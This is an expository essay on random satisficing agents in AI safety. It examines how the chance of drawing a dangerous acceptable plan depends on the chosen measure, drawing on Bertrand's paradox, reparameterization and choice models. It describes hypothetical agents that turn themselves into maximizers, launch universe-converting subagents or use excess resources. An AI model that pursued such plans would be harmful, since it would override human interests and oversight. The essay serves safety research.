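# How random satisficing depends on the way the options are described

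## Choosing at random among acceptable plans

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A random satisficer works out which plans are good enough and then draws one of them at random. The idea has some appeal in AI safety because such an agent seems less likely to go to extremes than one that always takes the top-scoring plan. But the agent needs a rule for how likely it is to draw each acceptable plan, and several rules that look reasonable at first can give very different chances of drawing a harmful one.

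### Satisficing and the threshold

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed a model of choice in which pay-offs have only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. It was a substitute for the model in which a rational agent attaches a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, ranks them all and picks the highest. Simon saw no evidence that people facing complicated choices make these computations. Someone selling a house may settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price, so that any offer above it is satisfactory and any below it is not. Psychologists call this dividing line an aspiration level. The seller, or a chess player, then looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, looks for an action that can lead only to outcomes in that set, and stops. Simon estimated that sixteen moves of a chess middle game allow roughly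 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, and in two test positions the procedure cut the number worth examining to fewer than 100.

The word "satisfice" followed in a 1956 paper. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) surveyed more than sixty years of the large literature on it and found that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing under risk but can do very well under uncertainty. The core of the definition has hardly changed. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a model of goal-directed choice, the target is still a range of acceptable outcomes rather than a single point.

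An artificial agent is usually modelled as having a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Its plans have uncertain results, so each plan has an expected utility: the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A threshold on outcomes alone does not make an agent stop once it has done enough, if the agent maximizes expected utility. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. If this agent maximizes expected utility, it will not stop after painting one car, because a plan with a 0.9999 probability of a pink car has a higher expected utility than a plan with a 0.999 probability, and more effort can always raise the probability further. The solution is to apply the threshold to the expected utility of the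 plan. If the threshold is 0.95, any plan that reaches it will do, and the agent has no reason to prefer 0.9999 to 0.96. From here on, an acceptable plan is one whose expected utility reaches the agent's threshold.

### What the threshold leaves open

A threshold sorts plans into acceptable and unacceptable ones but gives the agent no reason to take one acceptable plan over another. Simon warned that the procedure guarantees neither that a satisfactory action exists nor that there is only one. To choose among several satisfactory actions, the 1955 paper added a rule that people who examine alternatives one after another take the first satisfactory one. This rule is precise for the house seller, who receives offers in a definite order, but not for a chess player with two ways to force mate. Simon conceded that nobody had a theory of which one the player would look at first.

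Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, showed in 2015 how many plans this leaves open to a powerful agent. His agent has a utility function *u* that grows with the square of the number of paperclips it makes. Past 10<sup>100</sup> paperclips *u* also includes an exponential bonus, and past 10<sup>10000</sup> it gives a little weight to human frowns. The agent's threshold is an expected utility of 0.5. Within the next minute it can press a button that makes one paperclip, which meets the threshold if one paperclip is worth 1.

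Almost any plan is acceptable, as long as something presses the button. The agent could turn itself into a maximizer of *u*, which would press the button to get the first paperclip. It could also become a maximizer of some unrelated function *v*. If pressing the button raises *v*, a maximizer of *v* will press it, and if pressing lowers *v*, a maximizer of −*v* will, so for nearly any goal, either the goal or its opposite will work. The agent could send out a subagent to convert the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. It could rewrite itself as a machine that only presses buttons. It could write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, force people on Reddit to invent creative ways of pressing the button, and use the best one.

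In 2011 Armstrong argued that satisficers tend to become maximizers, since a maximizer of the same utility function will clear any threshold the satisficer could clear. By 2015 Armstrong thought the real problem was that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. The definition does not require the agent to do only the minimum needed to meet its goal, though people imagine that it does. What the agent does will therefore depend on accidents of its search algorithm, and nobody can predict it from the utility function and threshold alone.

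### Drawing a plan by lot

A satisficer can choose among its acceptable plans by drawing one at random. This rule is simple, it works whenever there is at least one acceptable plan, and there is an argument that it is safer than maximizing. Suppose a designer has penalized every harmful shortcut except one, and that shortcut has the highest expected utility of any plan. A maximizer is certain to take it. A random satisficer with a thousand acceptable plans, 999 of them harmless, takes it one time in a thousand if each plan is equally likely. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced Jessica Taylor's proposal of the quantilizer, an agent that draws at random from the top-scoring fraction of a given distribution over actions. It makes a looser version of the argument, that agents aiming for good strategies rather than the very best seem less likely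 to hit on extraordinary ones.

The argument needs most of the acceptable plans to be harmless. It also needs "most" to refer to the same thing as the agent's lottery. Both requirements show up once the probability is on paper:

P(danger) = m(D) / m(A)

Here A is the set of acceptable plans, and D is the set of dangerous plans, meaning acceptable plans that do serious harm the utility function leaves out. The measure m gives each set of plans a size, and the agent draws in proportion to size. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use the simplest measure, which counts the options in a set. Their satisficer chooses from a given set with a probability equal to the number of acceptable options in that set divided by the number of all acceptable options, or 0 if no options are acceptable.

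The odds of danger, the measure of the dangerous acceptable plans divided by that of the safe ones, are often easier to work with than the probability. If the odds are *o*, the probability is *o*/(1 + *o*). A safety filter that removes 90 per cent of the dangerous plans and none of the safe ones divides the odds by ten. If the odds were ten to one, they fall to one to one, and the agent still draws a dangerous plan half the time. If they were a thousand to one, they fall to a hundred to one, and the agent draws a dangerous plan about 99 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent here is measured by m, so a filter that catches nine out of ten dangerous plans on a list may remove far less than 90 per cent of their measure.

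The sets A and D do not depend on m. The utility function, the threshold and the agent's beliefs determine which plans belong to A, and the facts about harm determine which of those belong to D. But the numerator and denominator of the formula are sizes, and both depend on m. The weights below, invented for illustration, show how much these sizes can change for Armstrong's six plans. The example treats the fan-fiction plan as a nuisance rather than a serious harm, and all maximizers as dangerous.

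| Acceptable plan | Dangerous? | Equal weights | Heavy weight on the obvious plan | One unit for each goal *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button and stop | no | 1 | 95 | 1 |
| Become a dedicated button-presser | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fan fiction and Reddit | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Become a maximizer of *u* | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Become a maximizer of some other *v* | yes | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Cream cheese, then the button | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
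| m(D) / m(A) | | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/100 = 0.03 | 1,002/1,005 ≈ 0.997 |

One reason for the last column is that "some other *v*" covers a great many goals, and a thousand is a modest count of them. A reason for the middle column is that nearly anyone who had to make one paperclip would just press the button. Other weights could give any probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1, by dividing a total weight of *p* among the dangerous plans and 1 − *p* among the safe ones.

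A high threshold can remove this freedom by leaving only the worst plan acceptable. With a threshold of 2 instead of Armstrong's 0.5, making one paperclip no longer suffices. If the maximizer of *u* is the only plan on the list that makes more than one, the agent picks it under every measure that gives it any weight.

An agent needs a measure on the set of acceptable plans to draw one at random. Under Simon's rule, the agent takes the first acceptable plan it finds, so it needs only an order of search. Both methods choose each plan with the same probability if the agent searches by drawing plans independently at random, in proportion to the measure m, until it finds an acceptable one.

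### Measure, density and pushforward

In probability theory, a measure gives every set of plans a size that is never negative, and the combined size of two sets with no plan in common is the sum of their sizes. For three plans *a*, *b* and *c*, the counting measure gives {*a*, *b*} size 2 out of a total of 3. A measure with weights 1, 1 and 8 on *a*, *b* and *c* gives the same set size 2 out of 10.

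Multiplying every size by the same constant leaves m(D)/m(A) unchanged, so only relative sizes matter. But the total m(A) must be finite and greater than zero, so counting doesn't work when there are infinitely many acceptable plans. For example, if the agent may press the button at any instant during the minute, it has a continuum of plans, and infinity divided by infinity doesn't give a probability.

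For a continuum, one uses a density, which is a function of some coordinate, such as the time *t* in seconds. The area under the function over an interval is the measure of that interval. A constant density of 1/60 gives the first six seconds of the minute measure 6/60 = 0.1. A density of *t*/1800 also has total area 1 but gives more weight to later moments, so the same six seconds have measure 6²/3600 = 0.01.

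Suppose a press in the first six seconds would crush the hand of a technician who is still clearing the machine. Those two figures are then the probabilities of injury, and they differ tenfold although the agent has the same button, the same minute and the same threshold. A uniform density gives equal probability to equal parts of a stated coordinate or list. The constant density is uniform in time measured in seconds, but that doesn't make it neutral. Bertrand's paradox, from 1889, is the classic example of why the coordinate must be stated. The chance that a random chord of a circle exceeds a certain length has three different answers, depending on which coordinate is made uniform.

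The pushforward connects plans with their results. Suppose a map *g* sends each plan to the outcome it produces. A measure m on plans then induces a measure on outcomes, in which the size of a set of outcomes B is the size of the set of plans that lead into B:

(g<sub>*</sub>m)(B) = m({x : g(x) ∈ B})

Suppose nine of ten plans end with one paperclip and an otherwise normal world, and the tenth ends in cream cheese. Choosing uniformly among the plans gives these two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, whereas choosing uniformly among the outcomes gives them 0.5 each.

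So a lottery that is uniform over plans is in general not uniform over outcomes, and an agent that picks uniformly among plans will behave differently from one that picks uniformly among outcomes. A measure on plans determines the measure on outcomes, but assigning 0.5 to the paperclip outcome does not determine how to divide that probability among the nine plans that lead there. Turner and Tadepalli avoid this issue by defining their satisficer on outcome lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Their formula counts ten plans that lead to the same lottery once rather than ten times, which is a legitimate choice.

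### What fixes the measure?

Satisficing does not specify m. Simon's agent doesn't need one because it takes the first acceptable plan it finds. Armstrong's agent has no m, so its behaviour is undefined. An agent that picks at random has an m even if its designer never thought about it, because any program that draws plans will draw some more often than others. MIRI similarly acknowledged that the behaviour of quantilizers depends strongly on the distribution they draw from.

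A designer can simply choose a measure over the plans. The random satisficer is then as safe as that choice, and whether extreme plans are rare among the acceptable ones depends on how the designer listed or described the plans. The safety argument would be stronger if something other than the designer's choice determined the right measure. Candidates include the symmetries of the problem, how briefly a language can describe each plan, and how often some real process, such as a population of human planners, produces each plan. Even if none of these works, dangerous plans may be rare, or common, under nearly every measure a designer would be likely to use.

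## Bertrand's paradox and changes of variable

In the button example, the risk of injury changed tenfold when a density that grows with time replaced a constant one. Different uniform draws can also give different probabilities, so the problem is not limited to densities that may look contrived, like the growing one. An example is the chord problem from *Calcul des probabilités*, a probability textbook by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand.

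### A random chord

Bertrand asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is shorter than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. Later writers mostly ask for the probability that the chord is longer, so their answers are 1 minus his.

If the circle has radius 1, the side of the triangle is √3. By Pythagoras, a chord at distance *d* from the centre has length 2√(1 − *d*²), which exceeds √3 exactly when *d* is below 1/2. The probability that a random chord is longer than the side is therefore the probability that *d* is below 1/2, which depends on how one draws the chord.

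One way to choose a random chord is to pick two random points on the circumference and join them. We can rotate the triangle so that one of its corners is at one of the points, since this doesn't change the length of its sides. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side exactly when the other point lands on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

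One can also pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. Then *d* is uniform between 0 and 1, and the probability is 1/2. Or one can pick a random point inside the circle, uniformly by area, and draw the chord whose midpoint is that point. The chord is longer if its midpoint lies within 1/2 of the centre. These midpoints fill a circle of area π/4 inside the full circle of area π, so the probability is 1/4.

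These are Bertrand's three answers, but there are others. D'Agostini (2015), in *Bertrand 'paradox' reloaded*, found it curious that people usually overlook the simple method of choosing the length itself uniformly, from 0 up to the diameter, and marking off the chord with a compass. That gives 1 − √3/2, or about 13 per cent. All four methods can be written as densities of the same distance *d*:

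| What the draw makes uniform | Density of *d* | Probability that *d* is below *x* | Probability of a longer chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both endpoints, on the circumference | 2/(π√(1 − *d*²)) | (2/π) arcsin *x* | 1/3 |
| A point on a radius | 1 | *x* | 1/2 |
| The midpoint, by area | 2*d* | *x*² | 1/4 |
| The length | *d*/√(1 − *d*²) | 1 − √(1 − *x*²) | 0.134 |

Cufaro Petroni (2018) explained in *Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain* that each of Bertrand's solutions tacitly takes a different pair of coordinates to be uniform, and that these assumptions are incompatible. A midpoint that is uniform by area falls more often in an outer ring than in an inner ring of the same thickness, because the outer ring has more area. Its distance from the centre therefore has density 2*d* instead of 1. With this density, the radius calculation also gives 1/4.

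Bertrand concluded, in Norton's translation in *Problems for Probability*: "None of the three is wrong, none is correct, the question is badly posed." Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, proposed ruling out the midpoint method because all diameters share one midpoint and a single point has no area, so the method gives the set of all diameters probability zero. But a diameter is a chord with *d* exactly 0, which also has probability zero under the endpoint and radius methods, so the argument would rule out all three. The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to pick out one answer by symmetry, but *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) argues that the result still depends on how one selects the chords.

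Philosophers discuss the paradox mainly as a threat to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when no known reason favours any of them. In 1994 Louis Marinoff replied that Bertrand had treated several questions as one. Marinoff separated seven and allowed that there might be infinitely many, each with its own answer. Shackel objected that one can sensibly ask about random choice in general, and that the principle is supposed to handle ignorance of the method too. The designer of a random satisficer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because an agent has to run some particular method, and on either view a fully specified method has a definite probability.

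### Cubes and colours

The same conflict arises with a single quantity. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* describes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that produces cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm. If the side length is uniformly distributed, the probability that the next cube has a side shorter than 1 cm is 1/2. The area of a face runs from 0 to 4 cm², and these smaller cubes have a face area below 1 cm², so a uniform area gives 1/4. The volume runs from 0 to 8 cm³, and a uniform volume gives 1/8. Making the *k*-th power of the side uniform gives 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.

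It is harder to call one quantity basic and the other derived when the two are reciprocals than when they are a side and an area or volume. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes used a reciprocal pair, volume per unit of mass and mass per unit of volume, against the principle of indifference. Robert (2010), in *Reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability*, summarizes the objection by noting that a uniform distribution does not stay uniform when one changes from *v* to 1/*v*.

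Keynes also asked about the colour of a book that nobody has seen, and Norton works this case out in wavelengths and frequencies. Visible light has wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres, or frequencies from about 430 to 750 terahertz. The band from 400 to 500 nanometres takes up a third of the wavelength range, but it runs from 600 to 750 terahertz, which is 47 per cent of the frequency range. Physicists use both scales, and because frequency is inversely proportional to wavelength, a uniform distribution on one is never uniform on the other.

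### Plans that spend resources

Now suppose that an agent has one acceptable plan for each amount *x* of resources it could use, from 1 to 1,000,000 units, and that its utility function does not depend on *x*. Plans that use more than 100,000 units are the dangerous ones, because they seriously harm people by using up resources they need. The figures are invented, but an agent that could reach its goal with few resources or many would face a similar set of plans.

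If the draw is uniform in the amount, the dangerous plans take up 900,000 units of a range of 999,999, so the probability of danger is 90 per cent. If it is uniform in the base-10 logarithm of the amount, the range runs from 0 to 6 and the dangerous plans lie between 5 and 6, so the probability is 1/6, or 16.7 per cent. If it is uniform in the reciprocal of the amount, the range runs from 0.000001 to 1 and the dangerous plans lie between 0.000001 and 0.00001, so the probability is 0.000009/0.999999, or about nine in a million.

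These coordinates are all ordinary. An accountant would record the amount. A planner who first estimates whether a project will need tens, thousands or hundreds of thousands of units is thinking in logarithms. The reciprocal measures how much of the plan one unit of resources covers, much as some countries rate cars by kilometres per litre and others by litres per 100 kilometres. Yet danger is 100,000 times as probable when the draw is uniform in the amount as when it is uniform in the reciprocal.

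Changing the set of acceptable plans also has a different effect under each measure. The table shows what happens if a designer forbids plans that spend more than 200,000 units, or if a stricter threshold makes all plans below 10,000 units unacceptable.

| Coordinate made uniform | Probability of danger | With spending capped at 200,000 | With no acceptable plan below 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 90% | 50% | 90.9% |
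| Logarithm of the amount | 16.7% | 5.7% | 50% |
| Reciprocal of the amount | 9 in a million | 5 in a million | 9.1% |

The cap reduces the risk most, in absolute terms, where the risk was greatest. The stricter threshold barely changes the risk for the draw in the amount, since plans below 10,000 units made up only 1 per cent of that range, but it multiplies the risk by about 10,000 for the draw in the reciprocal. Half of that draw's probability was on plans that spend less than 2 units, and the agent loses most of its protection when these become unacceptable.

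### The density that a coordinate induces

All these figures come from a single formula. Let *y* = *f*(*x*) be the new coordinate, and suppose that *f* rises throughout the range from *a* to *b*, or falls throughout, so that no two plans get the same label. The agent draws *y* uniformly. The labels fill an interval of length |*f*(*b*) − *f*(*a*)|. The plans between *x* and *x* + d*x*, where d*x* is very small, have labels in an interval of length |*f*′(*x*)| d*x*, because the derivative *f*′ is the rate at which *f* stretches lengths. Their probability is the ratio of the two lengths, so the density on the amounts is

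g(*x*) = |*f*′(*x*)| / |*f*(*b*) − *f*(*a*)|

For the logarithm, *f*′(*x*) is 1/*x*, and the natural logarithm of 1,000,000 is about 13.8, so the density is 1/(13.8*x*). For the reciprocal, |*f*′(*x*)| is 1/*x*². A uniform draw in the amount gives the one-unit and million-unit plans equal density, but a uniform draw in the logarithm makes the density a million times higher at one unit than at a million, and a uniform draw in the reciprocal makes it a trillion times higher. In the cube factory, a uniform volume gives the side *s* the density 3*s*²/8, and the area under it from 0 to 1 is 1/8, as before.

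If the agent draws *y* from some density *h* instead of uniformly, the rule becomes g(*x*) = *h*(*f*(*x*)) |*f*′(*x*)|. D'Agostini derives this rule, including the absolute value, from cumulative probabilities. If *f* rises, the amount is at most *x* exactly when the label is at most *f*(*x*), and differentiating the probability of this event with respect to *x* gives *h*(*f*(*x*)) *f*′(*x*). If *f* falls, the amount is at most *x* when the label is at least *f*(*x*), and differentiating gives −*h*(*f*(*x*)) *f*′(*x*), where the minus sign cancels the negative sign of *f*′.

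For the resource plans, adding up the density over all amounts above *c* = 100,000 gives

P(danger) = |*f*(*b*) − *f*(*c*)| / |*f*(*b*) − *f*(*a*)|

The probability of danger depends only on the coordinate's values for the cheapest acceptable plan, the plan at the edge of danger, and the most expensive plan. Danger is more probable when the dangerous plans take up a larger part of the coordinate's range over the acceptable plans.

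### Reaching any probability

Since three values settle the matter, it is easy to build a coordinate that gives any desired probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Let *f* rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 − *p* over the safe plans, and in another straight line from 1 − *p* to 1 over the dangerous ones:

*f*(*x*) = (1 − *p*)(*x* − 1)/99,999, for *x* from 1 to 100,000

*f*(*x*) = 1 − *p* + *p*(*x* − 100,000)/900,000, for *x* from 100,000 to 1,000,000

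This function rises everywhere, so it is a valid way to label the plans. When the agent draws *y* uniformly between 0 and 1, it picks a dangerous plan whenever *y* exceeds 1 − *p*, which happens with probability *p*. The line over the safe plans must be nine times as steep as the line over the dangerous plans for *p* = 1/2, and 891 times as steep for *p* = 0.01. If *p* were 0 or 1, one of the lines would be flat and many plans would share a label.

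One may object that this coordinate has its corner exactly where the danger begins, and that nobody would come up with it without knowing where that is. However, the corner is not needed. Powers of the amount, *y* = *x*<sup>*k*</sup>, are smooth and pay no attention to the figure of 100,000, and for every *k* except 0 they give

P(danger) = (1 − 10<sup>−*k*</sup>) / (1 − 10<sup>−6*k*</sup>)

The probability is 99 per cent with *k* = 2, 68 per cent with *k* = 1/2, and 0.2 per cent with *k* = −1/2. As *k* approaches 0, the probability approaches 1/6, the value given by the logarithm. As *k* increases from large negative to large positive numbers, the probability rises continuously from near 0 to near 1, passing 50 per cent when *k* is about 0.29.

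The result shows that a distribution uniform in some coordinate can give any probability between 0 and 1. It doesn't show that all coordinates are equally sensible, and nobody measures spending by its 0.29th power. For a designer, the gap between the results from the three ordinary coordinates is probably more worrying, because someone could adopt any of these coordinates without thinking about it.

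Something similar holds for the chord. Shackel thought it likely that, for any number from 0 to 1, some measure on chords makes that number the probability that the chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. Swanson (2024) proved a sharper result in *The Principles of Probability*, using a formal logic that states the principle of indifference exactly. In this logic, if exchanging some names leaves all the background assumptions unchanged, the exchange must not change any probability. For the chord, this requires only that the distribution stay the same when the circle rotates.

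The proof takes any smooth enough distribution of midpoints that puts probability *p* within distance 1/2 of the centre, and turns it by a random angle. Turning keeps each midpoint at the same distance from the centre, so the probability of a longer chord is *p*. In this theorem *p* may also be 0 or 1, because a distribution can leave a whole region empty, which a uniform draw of a one-to-one coordinate can't do. Swanson concludes that the principle of indifference narrows down the possible distributions without always leaving a single one, not that the principle is wrong.

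### Relabelling the plans and changing the draw

It would be a mistake to infer that an agent becomes safer when somebody describes its plans in logarithms. A reparameterization, which relabels the same plans with other coordinates, changes no probability as long as the measure moves along with the labels. If an agent draws its spending uniformly in the amount and an engineer records the results on a logarithmic scale, 90 per cent of the readings will lie above 5. In the notation of the pushforward, a relabelling *f* turns the measure m into *f*<sub>*</sub>m and the set D of dangerous plans into the set *f*(D) of their labels, and

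(*f*<sub>*</sub>m)(*f*(D)) = m(D)

The same holds for the set A of acceptable plans, so the ratio m(D)/m(A) does not change. The probability changes only if someone replaces the transformed measure with one that is uniform in the new coordinate, which is a different lottery.

Cufaro Petroni shows the difference with a simpler example of Bertrand's. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 100 exceeds 50 with probability 1/2. Its square, *y*, lies between 0 and 10,000 and exceeds 2,500 in the same cases. The density of *y* is 1/(200√*y*), which integrates to 1/2 from 2,500 to 10,000. If the square is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 10,000, it exceeds 2,500 with probability 3/4.

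In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) base their interpretation of the paradox on this distinction. They define labelling invariance, which roughly means that relabelling turns one uniform measure into another, and read Bertrand's paradox as a proof that this property fails. They argue that this failure doesn't imply that labels affect the probabilities of events.

It is easy to mistake one operation for the other, because adding a name can look like bookkeeping. Suppose we know only that a number *c* lies between 0 and 1. Swanson's formal principle of indifference then implies nothing about how probable its values are. If we add a second number defined as 1 − *c*, the principle makes the distribution of *c* symmetric about 1/2. If we instead define the second number by a particular piecewise-linear function, *c* falls below 1/3 with probability 1/2. According to Swanson,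 the definition changes the problem because the enlarged set of assumptions no longer determines which of the two numbers was the original.

A designer who doesn't want to choose a measure might hope to average over all of them. Diederik Aerts and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi proposed an average of this kind for the chord in 2014, and Shackel criticized it in a 2024 book. In reply, Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, divides the range of a coordinate into cells of equal length. Any method of selecting densities at random that treats the cells alike then gives an average density that is uniform in that coordinate.

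The average over cells of equal length depends on the coordinate the designer chooses for measuring length. For the resource plans, it is 90 per cent with cells of equal amount and 16.7 per cent with cells of equal logarithm. Sassoli de Bianchi concedes the point and proves a general form of it, that no probability measure stays the same both when equal cells are rearranged and when they are stretched. For example, on the range from 0 to 2, treating equal cells alike forces the uniform measure. If a change of variable squeezes the half from 0 to 1 into the interval from 0 to 1/2 and spreads the other half over the rest, the interval from 0 to 1/2 then holds half the probability, while the uniform measure gives it a quarter. Sassoli de Bianchi holds that the missing notion of size has to come from the physical object that somebody throws, such as a stick or a pair of pebbles, but a list of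 plans comes with no such object.

Averaging over a short list of methods does not solve the problem either, because the result depends on which methods are listed. Equal weights on Bertrand's three methods give (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 13/36, or about 0.36, and adding D'Agostini's compass lowers the average to 0.30.

Van Fraassen complained that if the problem has to state which parameter is uniform, the principle of indifference has nothing left to determine. The same complaint applies to an agent that chooses "at random" among acceptable plans, because once the designer has named the coordinate, that coordinate determines the probabilities. If the designer doesn't name one, the programmer will still use one. A program that draws a whole number of units from 1 to 1,000,000 picks a dangerous plan 90 per cent of the time. A program that draws with equal chances from all the standard floating-point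 numbers in the same range does so only 17 per cent of the time. Computers store as many such numbers between 1 and 2 as between 65,536 and 131,072, so the draw is close to uniform in the logarithm.

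## Counting finitely many options

Both of those programs choose uniformly from a finite list, yet their probabilities of danger are very different. So the paradoxes remain even though a real agent has finitely many plans, because counting the plans requires a rule for when two entries on the list are the same plan.

### One plan or nine

Suppose an agent picks uniformly at random from a list of two acceptable plans, one safe and one dangerous. The probability of danger is 1/2. Now suppose the safe plan is to press a button, and the list includes nine versions of it that differ only in the second at which the agent presses. The list has ten entries, so the probability of danger is 1/10. If the dangerous plan has the nine versions instead, the probability is 9/10. With *s* safe entries and *d* dangerous ones, it is *d*/(*s* + *d*), so a suitable list can give any fraction between 0 and 1.

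Splitting every plan into the same number of versions doesn't change the odds of choosing a dangerous one, but real plans split unevenly. If each step can go nine ways, a one-step plan has nine versions and a ten-step plan has 9<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.5 billion. If an agent has one plan of each length and only the ten-step plan is dangerous, it does harm half the time when it picks uniformly between the two plans, but is almost certain to do harm when it picks uniformly among all the versions.

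To exploit this by adding harmless variants to the list, a designer must know which plans are harmless, and could then delete the others instead.

Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, used the same kind of splitting against the principle of indifference. Under that principle, someone who knows nothing about the size of the countries should think a man equally likely to live in France or Great Britain, and equally likely to live in France or Ireland. These judgements make the man twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France, but the principle also makes France and the British Isles equally likely.

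Keynes's remedy was to apply the principle of indifference only to indivisible alternatives. The principle does not apply if we know that one of the alternatives splits into two incompatible possibilities of the same form. For example, it applies to countries if "country" means something that cannot contain another country. If each of the original alternatives contains a definite number of indivisible ones, we can count those instead.

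Indivisible plans are hard to find. Pressing a button during a given second splits into pressing it during the first or second half, and each half splits again. In 1892, A. Nitsche proposed counting the smallest physically distinguishable intervals, which is close to claiming that real plans are finite in number. Keynes replied that we may not know how many such intervals there are, and that counting them might only give another system of measurement, as conventional as the old ones. Suppose a robot arm presses a button with varying force, and only the hard presses are dangerous. If the agent counts distinguishable presses, fitting a sensor that distinguishes twice as many gentle presses would halve the odds of danger without making any press safer.

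*On Having No Clue*, a forum post, starts with two possibilities, A and B, at 50 per cent each, and then splits A in two, which seems to call for a third each. The post describes the problem as circular, because defending the first list requires assuming that its entries are equally likely, which the list was meant to establish. A commenter replied that the split adds information. If someone flips a coin, and flips it again only after heads, the three possible courses of events have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If a program loops through three videos of these events, a third each is a reasonable guess. The commenter is right that the two cases differ, but they differ in the process that produces the events, and a bare list of plans doesn't specify a process.

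Robert accepts Keynes's objection but finds that the debate has lost much of its appeal, because statisticians now treat prior distributions as reference tools for handling data. That attitude suits a random satisficer less well, because it acts on its first draw, whereas enough data can outweigh a statistician's prior.

### Red buses and blue buses

Around 1960, economists and psychologists ran into duplicates while trying to predict what people choose. The psychologist Duncan Luce had proposed that each option *o* has a desirability *v*(*o*), and that a person chooses it with probability

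P(*o*) = *v*(*o*) / (sum of *v* over all available options)

A random satisficer that counts its plans follows Luce's rule, which chooses each option with probability proportional to its weight *v*. Here *v* is 1 for acceptable plans and 0 for the rest. Under Luce's rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on what else is available.

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu objected to Luce's rule with an example about records. Under the rule, someone who chooses a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony with probability 3/5 will choose the Debussy with probability only 3/7 once the shop stocks a second, equally good recording of the symphony. Daniel McFadden, another economist, gave the example its familiar form. Suppose two thirds of travellers drive and one third take the bus, and the company then adds a second bus that differs only in colour. Luce's rule keeps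 the ratio of drivers to passengers on each bus at two to one, so the shares become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. But drivers who don't care about the colour of a bus have no reason to switch to the bus.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this on people, because robots often use a version of Luce's rule to predict what people will do. In this version, the Boltzmann model, desirability is the exponential of a reward. In the study, 80 people recruited online chose between paths around an obstacle on a grid. One group chose between mirror-image paths to the left and right, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group had the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, but 41 per cent did. A model that treated the three right-hand paths as similar predicted 47.5 per cent. The difference from 41 per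 cent was not statistically significant in this group of 37 people.

A theory of human choice should account for a traveller's indifference to colour. A random satisficer follows whatever rule its programmer writes, so the rule doesn't have to match any existing behaviour. The programmer could still use the remedies from choice theory and make similar plans share their weight.

### Sharing weight among similar plans

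The economists Faruk Gul, Paulo Natenzon and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed one such remedy in 2014, the attribute rule. It treats an option as a bundle of attributes. A person first picks an attribute with probability proportional to its desirability, and then picks one of the options that have it. Suppose there are one car and two buses, and the only attributes are "car" and "bus", which are equally desirable. The car then gets 1/2 and each bus 1/4. Adding another bus lowers each bus's share but leaves the car's at 1/2.

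The result depends on the list of attributes. If "red" and "blue" also count, with the same desirability, there are four attributes. The car has one of them and gets 1/4. Each bus gets 1/4 for its colour and half of the 1/4 for "bus", which makes 3/8. The car's share is now less than the 1/3 it would get if each vehicle counted once.

Bobu and colleagues tested a model that replaces shared attributes with degrees of similarity. They describe each path, or trajectory, by a vector of numerical features and divide its weight by its total similarity to all the available trajectories. The similarity of two trajectories is proportional to exp(−*r*²/2σ²), where *r* is the distance between their feature vectors. The bandwidth σ determines how far apart two trajectories can be and still count as similar.

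In a random satisficer, all acceptable plans have the same reward, so only similarity affects their probabilities. In the ten-plan example, suppose that any two of the nine safe plans are 1 unit apart in feature space and the dangerous one is 10 units from each of them. The total similarity of a safe plan, counting itself, is 1 + 8*a* + *b*, where *a* = exp(−1/2σ²) and *b* = exp(−100/2σ²). For the dangerous plan it is 1 + 9*b*. Dividing the weights by these totals gives the following probabilities.

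| Bandwidth σ | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 100 | 10% |

With a small bandwidth, no plan resembles any other, and the rule again counts ten plans. With an intermediate bandwidth, the nine variants count as nearly one plan. With a very large bandwidth, all ten plans look alike and share the weight equally, so each again gets 10 per cent.

Bobu and colleagues fit σ to a sample of trajectories, but they still have to choose the features, which they list as a limitation. If people attend to a feature that the robot leaves out and that distinguishes every option from the others, their behaviour approaches the Boltzmann model, which counts every option separately. In 2023, Bobu and other colleagues learned features from people's answers about which trajectories were most alike.

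For a satisficer, the choice of features matters as much as the choice of coordinate did in the resource example. If the only feature is the number of paperclips made, and all ten plans make one paperclip, the probability of danger is 10 per cent at every bandwidth. A feature that records serious harm would separate the dangerous plan from the others, but a designer who could write that feature down could put it in the utility function.

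Sharing weight among similar plans isn't always the cautious choice either. It raised the danger here because the duplicates were safe, but treating the thousand maximizers in the table of Armstrong's plans as one plan lowers the probability of choosing a maximizer from about 0.997 to 0.5.

### MacAskill's measure over options

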